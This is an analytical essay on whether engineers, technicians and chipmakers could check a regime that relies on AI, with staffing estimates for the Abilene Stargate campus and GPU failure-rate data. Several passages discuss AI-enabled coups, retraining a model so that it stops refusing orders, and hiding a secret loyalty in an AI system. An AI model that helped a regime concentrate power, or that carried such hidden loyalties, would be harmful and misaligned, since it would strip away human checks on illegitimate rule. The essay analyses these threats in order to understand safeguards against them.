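# Running Existing AI or Building Better AI Without Human Engineers

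## How can engineers check a regime that depends on AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) services run in data centres, large buildings full of specialised computer chips, and need people to keep them running. Technicians replace broken parts, software engineers fix faults, researchers train better models and factory workers make new chips. A government that used AI to police its population or run its ministries would depend on these workers, much as earlier governments depended on soldiers and clerks. The workers could refuse to do their jobs, and the limit this possibility sets on a ruler's power is called the engineer-refusal check.

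The check matters most against a regime, meaning a person or small group that holds or seeks power illegitimately in a state or a company. Its strength depends on what the regime wants from its AI. The people who keep trained models and installed chips working are different from those who train new models and make new chips, many of whom work in other firms and other countries. A regime willing to settle for the AI it already has might need only the maintenance staff. If machines or loyalists could take over maintenance early, that regime would escape the check well before one that wants its AI to keep improving.

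### Why rulers need cooperation

The underlying idea is older than AI. Gene Sharp argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) that rulers draw all their power from the society they govern. He listed six sources: authority, the number of people who cooperate, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions (punishments). Engineers matter mainly for their skills and knowledge. In Sharp's account, rulers who use force still depend on others, because the police and soldiers who apply it can also stop helping. The more closely a ruler wants to control a society, the more help the ruler needs.

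Sharp argued that refusal can check a regime only if it is widespread, continues despite punishment, and has organisations behind it, since the regime can deal with isolated objectors "one by one".

In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Brian Martin (1989) thought Sharp's theory was too simple about why people go on cooperating. Status, skill, pay, gender and ethnicity divide a workforce. Favours tie some workers to the regime, and corruption or a part in past repression ties others. An employer whose workers leave can often recruit new ones. Sharp did allow that the effect of a refusal depends on how badly the ruler needs what the refusers supply, so the two differ less than they seem to. But Martin's point about recruits matters most here, because a regime may depend on a certain kind of work without depending on the particular people who do it today.

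### The argument that AI removes the check

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people. Like Sharp, it starts from the premise that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a working population. It then supposes that AI outperforms the best human experts and can control robots. Such systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and their makers could build them to obey one person, whereas human subordinates have to be persuaded, paid or frightened. If the population went on strike, AI workers could replace the strikers. The ruler could eventually discard even the supporters who had helped in the coup.

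An AI workforce would greatly reduce the number of people needed to run a large undertaking. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Anyone who runs an undertaking of that size has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable, but a small group with an AI workforce would not have to.

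Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accepts much of this reasoning. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the need for cooperation as a "natural check" on illegitimate power. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have required, and to refuse its help even when the request comes from Anthropic. But Claude's refusals come from training, and further training can change them. A regime whose models would not carry out its orders would first need engineers willing and able to retrain them.

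The AI that replaces the strikers still needs human staff to run it. Forethought takes such staff into account when it describes company heads who replace their researchers with obedient AI, and it recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI can do their jobs. But its central cases assume AI that can do physical as well as mental work, including the upkeep of data centres. That leaves open the years before AI reaches that point, when it can do only some of the staff's jobs.

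How well engineers can check a regime then depends largely on the order in which AI takes over jobs. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a company automates AI research first, other desk work next and physical work last. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a commercial reason to expect companies to automate research early, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable labour and automating their work is most profitable. If events follow that order, the last people a regime cannot do without may be hands-on technicians, and a regime that gives up on better AI will have gained less freedom than it hoped. However, a government can probably find loyal technicians more easily than loyal scientists.

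### What a working AI service rests on

The AI stack is everything that a working AI service needs, and its layers fail at very different speeds.

The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are at the top. Training produces them, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. Weights are a file, so they do not wear out, and they stay the same if a researcher resigns. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model.

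Serving software loads the weights onto chips, splits large models across several chips, queues users' requests and sends back the answers. It relies on operating systems and on programs that assign work to machines. Software does not wear out, but the conditions around it change. Disks fill up, security certificates expire, surges of traffic expose unknown faults, and intruders find a way in. Engineers watch for these problems and fix them, at night if necessary.

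The chips do the arithmetic. They sit in servers alongside memory, fans or cooling plates, and power supplies, and any of these parts can fail. A technician replaces the faulty part with a spare, for as long as there are spares. Cables and switches connect the chips so that thousands can work on a single job. They also link the data centre to its users.

The AI also depends on its building, cooling and power. If the cooling pumps stop, the chips overheat and shut down within minutes. Transformers, batteries and backup generators need inspection and repair. The electricity grid's staff usually work for a different employer, so a regime could lose its AI to a walkout at the power utility even if it had won over every employee of its AI company.

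### Three aims a regime might have

How much of this labour a regime needs depends on its ambition. Freezing means running and repairing the existing models and chips, with no better models and no new chips. Improving on installed chips adds the work of training better models on that hardware. Full advance adds the work of designing, making and installing new chips.

| Aim | Work it adds | People it adds |
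|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Running the service, fixing software, swapping parts from stock, keeping intruders out, maintaining cooling and power | Operations engineers, data-centre technicians, electricians, security staff |
| Improving on installed chips | Finding better training methods, preparing data, running and repairing long training jobs, testing the results, fitting the serving software to new models | AI researchers, training engineers, data specialists |
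| Full advance | Designing chips, making them and their memory, building the machines that make them, putting up new data centres and power supply | Chip designers, factory staff, toolmakers, construction crews, most of them at outside suppliers |

The borders between these categories are not perfectly sharp. A security patch counts as freezing because it keeps the present service running. Retraining a model to stop refusing orders does not, even if the model becomes no more capable, because it requires the skills of people who train models. A regime that wants only today's capabilities could therefore still need a few researchers at the start.

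A regime also can't run its existing AI forever without improving it, because chips fail and spares run out. At the far extreme is what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could maintain and multiply themselves with no humans alive. A regime can manage with much less self-sufficiency than that, because it can hire or conscript people.

### Two clocks

Whether a refusal to work has force depends on two lengths of time. Time to harm is how long after staff walk out the regime loses AI capacity it cannot do without. Time to replace is how long the regime needs to fill the gap with AI, robots, loyalists, recruits or coerced workers. A walkout constrains the regime when time to harm is shorter than time to replace, and otherwise causes only minor disruption.

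In a hypothetical case, a regime has 100,000 chips and needs 60,000 of them for surveillance and administration. Its maintenance staff walk out, and unrepaired faults then disable 1,000 chips a day, so the 40,000 spare chips run out after 40 days. Finding, vetting and training a new crew takes 90 days, so the regime must either bargain or lose services it relies on.

Now suppose AI tools can deal with half of the faults. Losses fall to 500 chips a day, and the time to harm doubles to 80 days. The regime also needs a smaller replacement crew, which it can assemble in 60 days. When that crew starts work, 70,000 chips are still running and the walkout has failed. The staff lost their leverage even though half of the faults still needed human repair, because partial automation delayed the harm and let the regime replace them sooner.

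Real breakdowns are less regular than this. One failed pump or bad software update can stop a whole building in an afternoon, while a quiet site with redundant equipment may run for some time with little attention. The comparison also has to be made separately for each job. A regime that has replacements ready for everyone except its network engineers is still vulnerable if the network fails before it can find new ones. The regime can also train a reserve before anyone walks out, which shortens the time it needs to replace people, so a long quiet period does not prove that the check still works.

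If the researchers leave instead, the existing AI keeps running as before. A regime content to stop improving its AI loses nothing it needs, so the researchers' absence never harms it. A regime competing with another state may be more vulnerable. If its models would fall dangerously behind in 18 months and rebuilding a research team would take 24, the researchers have leverage over it. Choosing to stop improving its AI removes that leverage only if the regime can tolerate ageing models while its rivals improve theirs.

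### Numbers, coordination and pressure

Comparing the time to harm with the time to replace assumes that a walkout happens, but somebody has to organise it, and most walkouts are partial. If a quarter of the maintenance crew in the invented case stay at work and repair a quarter of the faults, losses fall to 750 chips a day and the time to harm rises from 40 days to 53. That alone would not save the regime, because replacing the crew takes 90 days. But those who stay can also teach the newcomers. If their teaching cuts the time to replace to 50 days, the refusal fails because the replacements are ready three days before the harm would occur.

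Whether engineers can stand in for one another matters more than how many of them the regime needs. Suppose twenty engineers can all do the same job and the regime needs only one of them. If each has an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the rest, the chance that all twenty refuse is about 1 percent. Suppose instead that the regime needs twenty specialists, each the only person who understands one part of the system. If each has a 20 percent chance of refusing, again independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 99 percent. Written instructions, cross-training, and AI assistants that let a generalist do a specialist's work all move a workforce from the second situation towards the first.

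Each person's decision depends on what they expect the others to do. An engineer who expects colleagues to stay has little reason to risk prison for a symbolic protest, while one who expects the whole team to leave may find it harder to remain. Sharp's insistence on organisations matters here because unions, professional bodies and even informal staff networks let people learn what the others will do. A small team can reach an understanding more easily than a large one, but the regime can also watch it more easily.

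A small group of specialists is also easier to buy off. Paying a few dozen of them ten times their salary would barely affect a state's budget, while buying off an army or a civil service is expensive. Martin's other ties, such as complicity in earlier abuses, also work best on a small group whose members the regime knows by name.

Coercion is less dependable. Sharp held that rulers need more than grudging, outward compliance and cannot get it by compulsion. That seems right for some engineering work. A supervisor who does not understand an obscure software fault cannot tell whether the engineer investigating it is stuck or stalling. The claim is weaker for routine work, where anyone can see whether the technician has replaced the server and whether it has come back on. A good part of the work that freezing requires is routine repair, so threats probably work better on a maintenance crew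 than on a research team.

### During a seizure of power and afterwards

Refusal works differently in the days when a group is taking power than in the years when it holds power. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson draws on a book by Naunihal Singh to explain how military coups work. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to make everyone believe that the coup has already succeeded. They seize a radio station and announce victory, and people believe them because nobody openly opposes them. The plotters may win with a tenth of the army if the other soldiers don't know how their comrades feel.

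A struggle of that kind can be over in days. In the invented case above, the maintenance crew needed 40 days to do any harm, which is far too slow to decide the struggle. Engineers' refusal at this stage matters more as a signal, since a public walkout at a leading AI company would show officers and officials that the outcome is still open. Refusal also matters if the plan needs new technical work beforehand. Forethought judged in 2025 that hiding a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system would take so much technical labour that someone would very likely notice. It expected that protection to fade once AI could do the labour.

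After a group seizes power, even slow damage has time to weaken its rule. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where dissatisfaction with a military government was so widespread that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The country could not function well without the people who no longer wanted to cooperate. He added that sufficiently powerful AI might have let the soldiers replace them.

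A regime that survives its first months has time to train loyal crews, write down what the old staff knew, and automate more of the work. It also now has police to deter another walkout. Meanwhile, its chips age and its stock of spare parts shrinks. By the fifth year, it may be able to replace the operations engineers who could have stopped it in the first month, but it may have come to depend on a foreign chip supplier whose refusal to sell would have made no difference at the start.

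## Who keeps trained models and installed hardware running?

A freezing regime still needs a large and varied workforce, and many of the people in it never work with a model. They differ greatly in how long their work can wait and how quickly the regime could replace them.

### What happens when the work stops

On-call software staff keep large online services working and repair them when they fail, work known as site reliability engineering (SRE). They can do nearly all of it remotely. Network staff also work mostly remotely, but someone has to be on site to replace a cable or a switch.

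Hardware technicians have to be in the building. The cloud company Oracle runs the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI. It wanted applicants for jobs there to be willing to live within 50 miles, Data Center Dynamics reported in *Oracle hiring for Abilene, Texas, Stargate data center roles*. Logistics staff order the parts that technicians install, and guards control who gets in.

Electrical and cooling engineers look after transformers, circuit breakers, pumps and backup generators. Quartz, drawing on the Uptime Institute, a data-centre industry body, describes teams that work around the clock to do preventive maintenance and respond to failures. Power plant and grid operators keep electricity flowing to the site.

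The table gives rough estimates of what would happen if one group stopped work, everyone else stayed, and all the equipment was in good condition at the start.

| Job | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call software staff | Usually nothing, but a crash or bad update can take the service down | Certificates expire, disks fill up and security holes stay open; partial outages are likely | Service probably down or open to intruders |
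| Network staff | Traffic flows around a broken link, but a wrong setting can cut off a site | Some backup routes have failed, so one more fault can isolate a hall | Large parts of the fleet unreachable |
| Hardware technicians | A few servers stand idle | More servers stand idle, but the service copes | Serious loss of capacity, depending on the failure rate |
| Electrical and cooling engineers | Automatic controls cope unless a major part fails | Filters clog, leaks grow and backup generators go untested | Whole halls shut down |
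| Security guards | Nothing stops | Nothing stops unless someone attempts theft or sabotage | The same, with more time for an attempt |
| Parts logistics | Nothing stops, because technicians use spares on site | The commonest spares run short | Repairs rely on parts stripped from dead servers |
| Power plant and grid operators | Blackouts possible within minutes or hours | No dependable grid supply | No dependable grid supply |

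Losing technicians or logistics staff has a slow, fairly predictable effect. The effect of losing software, network, electrical or cooling staff depends on when the next serious fault occurs. AI hardware makes such faults worse. According to *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a rack of AI servers draws 40 to 50 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 in a traditional installation, and heat can surge within seconds when a large job starts.

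Suppose a campus averages one fault every 60 days that would shut a hall unless somebody intervened. It has about a 60 percent chance of getting through a month without one. A regime with ten such campuses should expect about five of these faults that month, so it would almost certainly lose some capacity but would be unlikely to lose everything at once.

Grid operators have the shortest deadline, because supply has to match demand at every moment. How much the regime depends on them varies with how its sites get their power. In a fact sheet on its Stargate sites, Oracle (2025) describes Abilene as drawing mainly on the Texas grid, with gas turbines for backup. Its planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, will have its own gas-fired microgrid, separate from the local network. Such a site could keep running through a utility walkout, but it would need its own turbine crew and a steady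 supply of gas.

Water is less of a weak point than people often assume. The Abilene data center's cooling system recirculates its water, so a strike at the local water utility would have little effect on the chips. Oracle expects each building to need about 12,600 gallons a year for maintenance, roughly a tenth of what an average American household uses.

Most of the work that cannot wait is responding to live faults in power, cooling, networks and software. Staff can put off replacing a failed server, restocking spare parts or testing a generator, but the consequences may arrive all at once. For example, a fault in an untested generator may go unnoticed until the grid fails.

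### Counting the staff at Abilene

Published job figures for the Abilene campus range from 57 to 2,350. The campus is a useful example because it is large and already operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the campus's computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts (MW). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a data centre's total demand is typically about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. That would put Abilene at around 1,070 MW, close to the 1,200 MW its developers planned.

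The lowest figure, 57 full-time jobs, is also the oldest and was given for a different project. It comes from the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (December 2021), which announced a campus that would begin at 200 MW and host Bitcoin mining. Lancium is the energy company that owns the site. When President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, Bloomberg News found the figure still listed in city documents as the minimum number of jobs the project had to create. The city had also given the project an 85 percent discount on its property taxes.

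A developer has good reason to keep a binding minimum low, since exceeding it carries no penalty. The minimum may also have changed. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for an economic development award, says the city and county amended the tax agreements as the project grew, partly to reflect additional jobs.

Estimates of about 100 jobs refer to the first phase. The Texas Economic Development Council (2024) reported a projection of 100 highly skilled jobs when the plan was for two buildings. Crusoe, the company constructing the data centres, told Bloomberg it expected more than 100, including data-centre technicians, turbine plant operators and maintenance workers. After the plan grew to eight buildings, the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) raised the projection to 400, or at least 50 per building. The agency's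 award entry describes its targets as "intentionally conservative".

Oracle's numbers are much higher. In a September 2025 fact sheet, it promised nearly 1,700 on-site jobs across Abilene and a possible 600 MW expansion nearby. Microsoft later acquired the expansion site (Epoch AI, *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, 2026). Pitcock, an Oracle senior vice president, writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (2026) that the company's sites typically employ more than a thousand people as operations grow. Oracle representatives gave Hunt, McAfee and Walden a figure of 1,000 long-term jobs for Abilene alone (*Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, 2026).

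The 2,350 figure comes from The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), an economic forecast that includes multiplier effects, such as jobs at suppliers and in the shops where data-centre workers spend their wages. Most of those people could miss work and all the chips would keep running.

Oracle has an interest in a high job estimate because it needs communities to accept its data centres. In November 2026, US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Oracle's co-chief executive, Mike Sicilia, responded that technology companies should hire people who live near their data centres (Stan, 2026, *Oracle co-CEO says tech made a 'classic mistake' selling data centres*). Critics of the tax breaks get their most striking comparison from the lowest estimate. Quartz compared the 57 jobs with a peak construction crew of 4,000, a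 ratio of 70 to 1, but added that the real headcount would probably be higher.

Companies at other sites also project more jobs than they are required to provide. *Project Jupiter* (Pitcock, 2026) forecasts about 1,500 long-term jobs at the New Mexico campus, where the agreements require 775. *The most well-staffed data center in Illinois?* (Raju, 2026) reports that the developer CyrusOne projects 100 jobs in Illinois, where a state document requires 25.

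Much of the spread at Abilene disappears once each figure is divided by the capacity it was meant for.

| Figure for Abilene | Jobs | Jobs per MW at 1,200 MW | Capacity the figure was meant for | Jobs per MW at that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum from the 2021 plan | 57 | 0.05 | 200 MW | 0.29 |
| First phase | 100 | 0.08 | 200 MW | 0.50 |
| Development agency, eight buildings | 400 | 0.33 | 1,200 MW | 0.33 |
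| Oracle, 2026 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 1,200 MW | 0.83 |
| Oracle, 2025, with expansion | 1,700 | 1.42 | 1,800 MW | 0.94 |

Spread over a full 1.2-gigawatt campus, the 2026 Oracle figure is more than 17 times the old minimum. Matched to the right capacity, the highest ratio is only about three times the lowest. (The 2021 plan did allow for later growth beyond a gigawatt, and if the 57 jobs were supposed to cover that too, the old figure really was very low.)

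Shift schedules are another check on the staffing numbers. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times takes about five people on ordinary contracts, allowing for leave and illness. A staff of 57 could fill 11 posts at any moment, including guards, which is fewer than two for each of Abilene's eight buildings. It is hard to believe that this is the full crew. A staff of 400 could fill 80 posts, or ten per building, and 1,000 could fill 200.

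Microsoft's figures support the lower half of that range. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the company expects "hundreds" of long-term roles at a planned campus in Pecos, Texas, that will add 2 gigawatts of capacity. If that means fewer than 1,000 people, the campus would employ fewer than 0.5 people per MW. Microsoft is also one of the few companies to have published a count of people already at work. Bloomberg cites a 2024 company report of 325 employees across all its Texas data centres, with 791 employees and contractors expected by the end of 2026. Including contractors can greatly increase any of these totals, because outside firms often supply guards and maintenance crews.

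A reasonable range for a 1.2-gigawatt campus is 400 to 1,000 people on site. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has as much computing power as about a million H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used for comparison. Even with Oracle's larger staff, each worker would look after the equivalent of about a thousand H100s.

### From one campus to a national fleet

The size of a national workforce depends mostly on how much computing the regime wants to keep. Epoch AI estimates that powering every AI chip sold by the major manufacturers as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. A regime with a third of that capacity, or 10 gigawatts, would need about 3,300 to 8,300 people on site, at 0.33 to 0.83 people per megawatt.

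The regime would also need software and network staff. Their number would not grow in proportion to the number of buildings, because one team can run the same software at many sites. Assuming 2,000 of them, a figure that could easily be wrong by half, the total would be 5,300 to 10,300 people. Keeping all 30 gigawatts running would take 12,000 to 27,000 people on the same assumptions. These totals exclude electricity grid staff.

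Future fleets will be larger. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 gigawatts of installed US data-centre capacity by 2030. Staffing all of it at the same ratios would take 39,000 to 98,000 people on site. But the forecast covers all kinds of data centres, including those for email and online shops. A regime interested only in its AI could leave many of those to their usual owners.

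These estimates also assume that big and small sites need the same number of staff per MW. Small sites probably need more, since every building needs a guard and somebody who can deal with a power fault. A regime that concentrated its AI on a few large campuses would need fewer people, but a walkout at any one of them would affect more of its AI.

### How the numbers compare with research and chipmaking

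Chipmaking employs far more people than running the chips does. According to their annual reports, Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, had about 36,000 employees in January 2025, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, had more than 83,000 at the end of 2024, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, had about 44,000. Together, these three companies, based in three countries, employed more than 160,000 people, not counting the makers of memory, chemicals and other equipment. Not all of them work on AI chips, but a regime that wanted to build better AI, rather than only run existing systems, would need a good part of this workforce, and most of it would probably be outside its borders.

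The companies that train frontier models employ far fewer people. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a few thousand employees at most, many of them in sales, policy or administration, though both have grown since. A research team able to improve models on installed chips might therefore be smaller than the workforce that maintains a 10-gigawatt fleet.

So a regime that gives up on better models sheds few workers. It saves far more labour by giving up on new chips and new buildings. But without researchers, it no longer depends on a small group whose members are hard to replace. The workers it still needs are more numerous, and each has less leverage.

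### Work that a freezing regime can drop

Construction takes the most labour. CSIS estimates that building one megawatt of data-centre capacity takes about five person-years of skilled labour, and building the power generation for it takes another six. For a 1.2-gigawatt campus, that comes to 6,000 person-years for the data centre and 7,200 for the power supply. Building the data centre alone takes as much labour as running it for 6 years with a staff of 1,000, or for 15 years with a staff of 400. A regime that only runs existing AI needs none of this construction labour unless it has to rebuild something.

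It can also drop the crews who install each new generation of chips and test new data halls before they open, the software engineers who prepare new features, and the staff who negotiate with customers. Some of the jobs in Oracle's forecasts may be of these kinds, since Pitcock describes a workforce that will "grow, and evolve over time", but Oracle does not publish a breakdown.

Lowering service standards would save more. Commercial operators keep spare capacity for surges in demand, so actual use of AI chips is about 60 percent, according to CSIS. A regime could turn away ordinary customers at busy times and keep the machines for its own purposes. It would also free the chips that had been training new models, and both steps would lengthen the time to harm.

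In an emergency, the regime could also stretch the remaining staff. On ordinary contracts, 400 people fill 80 posts, but 160 could fill them by working 12-hour shifts seven days a week. If half the posts were for work that could wait, 80 people might be enough. The site could then keep running for several weeks after three-quarters of the staff walked out, provided those who stayed had the right mix of skills. But they would make more mistakes as they tired, and a mistake around high-voltage equipment can kill someone or shut down a building.

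### How hard the staff are to replace

Employers already struggle to fill these jobs. Quartz reports that 51 percent of data-centre operators in the Uptime Institute's 2024 survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates. Skills gaps were most common in junior and mid-level operations (reported by 39 percent of operators), followed by electrical work (33 percent) and mechanical work (30 percent). The difficulty persisted into December 2026, when *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reported that half of US technician jobs had been advertised for more than a month.

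A labour shortage makes workers slower to replace, but much of today's shortage exists because companies are opening new sites and competing for the same people. A fleet that isn't growing needs no staff for new sites. If the regime controlled the whole industry, it could also move willing workers from halted projects and less important sites. The staffing company Kelly Services recommends recruiting from telecommunications and grid operations, according to Kalser (2026), in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*. A government could do the same, but it would have to avoid taking too many workers from the grid, which its data centres also need.

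Training times vary widely between jobs. Oracle plans a paid 12-week course for data-centre technicians in New Mexico that requires no degree or experience. It also recruits military veterans, and Pitcock argues that their experience of critical systems suits them to the work. A state could presumably use serving soldiers too. Hardware technicians have little leverage on their own, because their absence would take many weeks or months to do serious harm and a newcomer can learn the basics in 12 weeks. New technicians would still need experienced supervisors.

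Electricians and cooling specialists are in a stronger position. Their apprenticeships take four to five years, according to CSIS, and work at AI facilities often requires further training in dense power systems and liquid cooling. No regime could train replacements during a walkout, so it would have to find people who were already qualified.

If the regime halted construction, maintenance crews would be easier to staff because the electricians who built the data centres would be available. CSIS estimates that each megawatt of AI data centre takes about 1,800 electrician-hours to build, or roughly 1,080 electrician-years for a 1.2-gigawatt campus. These electricians know the equipment and may have wired the building they would maintain.

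Electricians might refuse to work too, and they are better organised than most software staff. Oracle expects local unions to fill many of the construction jobs at its New Mexico and Wisconsin campuses. Electricians' unions already have members at many sites and at the power companies. If maintenance and construction electricians walked out together, they would be much harder to replace than either group alone.

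Housing could slow a replacement crew at remote sites. In Abilene, Hunt and colleagues found that average rents had risen nearly 50 percent in a year, to almost $2,600 a month, and that data-centre workers were asking a homeless shelter for help finding housing. A regime could put its people in barracks or in trailers left behind by the builders, so the delay would be days or weeks.

Retirement works on a longer timescale. Almost a quarter of data-centre staff could retire over the next decade (Cawley, 2026, *Almost a quarter of data center staff could retire*). A campus with 1,000 workers would lose about 25 people a year, and an ordinary training programme could replace that many. Their tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, is harder to replace. Cawley's article includes the line "Well, Michael used to do that...", and a regime that freezes for ten years will face this problem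 more often as the people who installed its equipment leave, though it can use those years to have them write down what they know.

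## How long do installed chips last without replacements?

If hardware technicians walked out, the harm would grow only as fast as the hardware failed. Published annual failure rates for AI chips range from less than 1 percent to more than 20 percent, mostly because the people quoting them count different events.

An interruption is any stop in a job that runs across many chips. A curable fault puts a machine out of use until a person or a program restarts it, resets it or replaces a part. A permanent loss is a chip that will never work again. The attrition rate is the percentage of installed chips lost each year, counting only permanent losses. A large training job can stop several times a day even when almost none of the chips it runs on are permanently lost.

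### Interruptions in training runs

The most quoted data come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades. The paper attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, 72 to the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them, 54 to software bugs, and 35 to network switches and cables.

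Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, turns these counts into a yearly failure rate. Dividing the 220 GPU and memory faults by 16,384 chips gives 1.34 percent in 54 days, or about 9 percent a year, which Shilov multiplies by three to get 27 percent over three years. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats every interruption as a dead chip, so a chip that crashed, restarted and crashed again would count twice. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the rest. More than three chips may have died, since automation can move a job to another machine and leave the dead chip for later. The 9 percent is probably close to an upper limit on the share of chips that Meta lost for good in a year.

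Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* puts the H100 at one failure per 50,000 hours, which would come to 17.5 percent a year. Meta's 54 days amount to about 21 million chip-hours, and dividing those by all 419 unexpected interruptions gives 50,700 hours. Epoch AI's figure therefore probably includes software bugs and bad cables, so it has the same problem as a measure of chip lifetime. It is the right measure of how often a training job will stop, which is what Epoch AI uses it for.

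Interruption rates also depend on how well a company manages its machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The Llama 3 rate works out to 3.8, assuming eight chips per server. Faulty GPU computing was once the leading cause of interruptions, but its share fell to 7.4 percent after Meta's engineers addressed particular failure modes and began isolating malfunctioning chips quickly. Memory faults then became the leading cause, at 22.9 percent.

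### Faults that a restart or a new part cures

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, installed in 63 servers. Shilov's method would convert that to an attrition rate of 22 percent a year. But ten of the failures carried numbered fault codes from Nvidia's driver software, and the standard response to each code was to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server. The other seven included slow machines and servers that had dropped off the network.

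The share of faults that a restart can fix varies widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 22.7 percent across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and 73 percent in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Part of the gap may come from company policy. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that suspends a failed job, runs diagnostic tests on the machines and restarts in place only if it has not removed any of them. A more cautious operator will remove more machines and so restart fewer jobs in place. *Leto* groups faults that need only a hardware reset with those that need a replacement, so the 77 percent of ByteDance failures that a restart did not fix were not all dead chips.

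IBM's data come closer to measuring technicians' work. According to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), about 2 percent of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed each month over two years, and 5 percent in the worst case. The main cause was the board that carries a server's eight GPUs. IBM had to take servers with this fault out of the cluster, and the vendor fixed or replaced most of them. IBM's own team could swap failed memory modules much faster. The most frequent fault was a slowdown in the link between a GPU and the rest of its server, and a reset fixed at least 95 percent of these slowdowns.

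At 2 percent a month, crashes would disable roughly 24 percent of the fleet in a year if nobody repaired the servers. Most of their chips would still be sound, but they would be useless without a working board or memory.

### Chips lost for good

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports how many chips operators replaced in Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer that researchers across the United States use for scientific and AI work. Over 895 days, operators replaced four of 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, because they would not start up. Over 146 days, they replaced two of 608 H100s because of memory faults. Those counts imply annual replacement rates of about 0.4 percent for the A100s and 0.8 percent for the H100s.

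Six failed chips are too few for a reliable forecast. Two H100s failed in 146 days, which could plausibly happen with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent a year. The chips were also used less heavily than they would be in a commercial data centre, with average utilisation of 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s. Even so, serious errors far outnumbered replacements. Cui and colleagues logged 14,821 serious errors on the A100s, or about 3,700 for every chip replaced, and 1,821 on the H100s, or about 900 for every chip replaced.

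Delta's low attrition depended on people resetting the machines. On an average A100 server, a small control processor inside one of the GPUs failed every 590 hours, and clearing the fault took a reset or a reboot. If nobody had done this and the faults had struck at random, half of the A100 servers would have been out of use within 17 days. The actual decline would have been slower, because these errors often recur on the same machine. The H100s had only three such errors in 146 days, though each H100 server had an uncorrectable memory error that called for a reset about once every two and a half years. Losing the people who reset machines would therefore hurt a regime with many older chips long before losing its supply of new chips would. An engineer or a program can do most resets remotely.

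Recovery times varied widely. One control-processor fault on Delta kept a server out of use for 23 hours while staff cleared its other jobs and rebooted it. Recovery from a memory fault on another server took two minutes.

The best records for chips older than three years come from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22 percent) failed, and the other 15,099 were still working when their records ended.

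The 22 percent may understate the problem. The machine had places for about 19,000 GPUs but used more than 30,000 over its life, so the operators fitted more than 10,000 replacements, over twice the number of recorded failures in the older batch. They must have removed many chips that still worked. If they picked the ones most likely to fail, the records leave out failures that a regime without new chips would have had.

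A chip's position in the cabinet made a large difference to how long it lasted. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that over 95 percent of chips in the bottom cage of Titan's cabinets, nearest the cold air, survived three years. Six-year survival was above 90 percent for the lowest chips in that cage and above 60 percent for the highest, which means attrition of up to about 1.8 and 8.5 percent a year, respectively.

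Goedecke also traced the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" to an anonymous investor's Twitter post quoting an unnamed Google architect. He counters it with Google's statement that some of its own AI chips were still running at full load after eight years, and a February 2026 remark by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired an A100 server. Company executives have reasons to make their hardware sound durable, but their claims are on the record.

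### How fast a fleet would shrink

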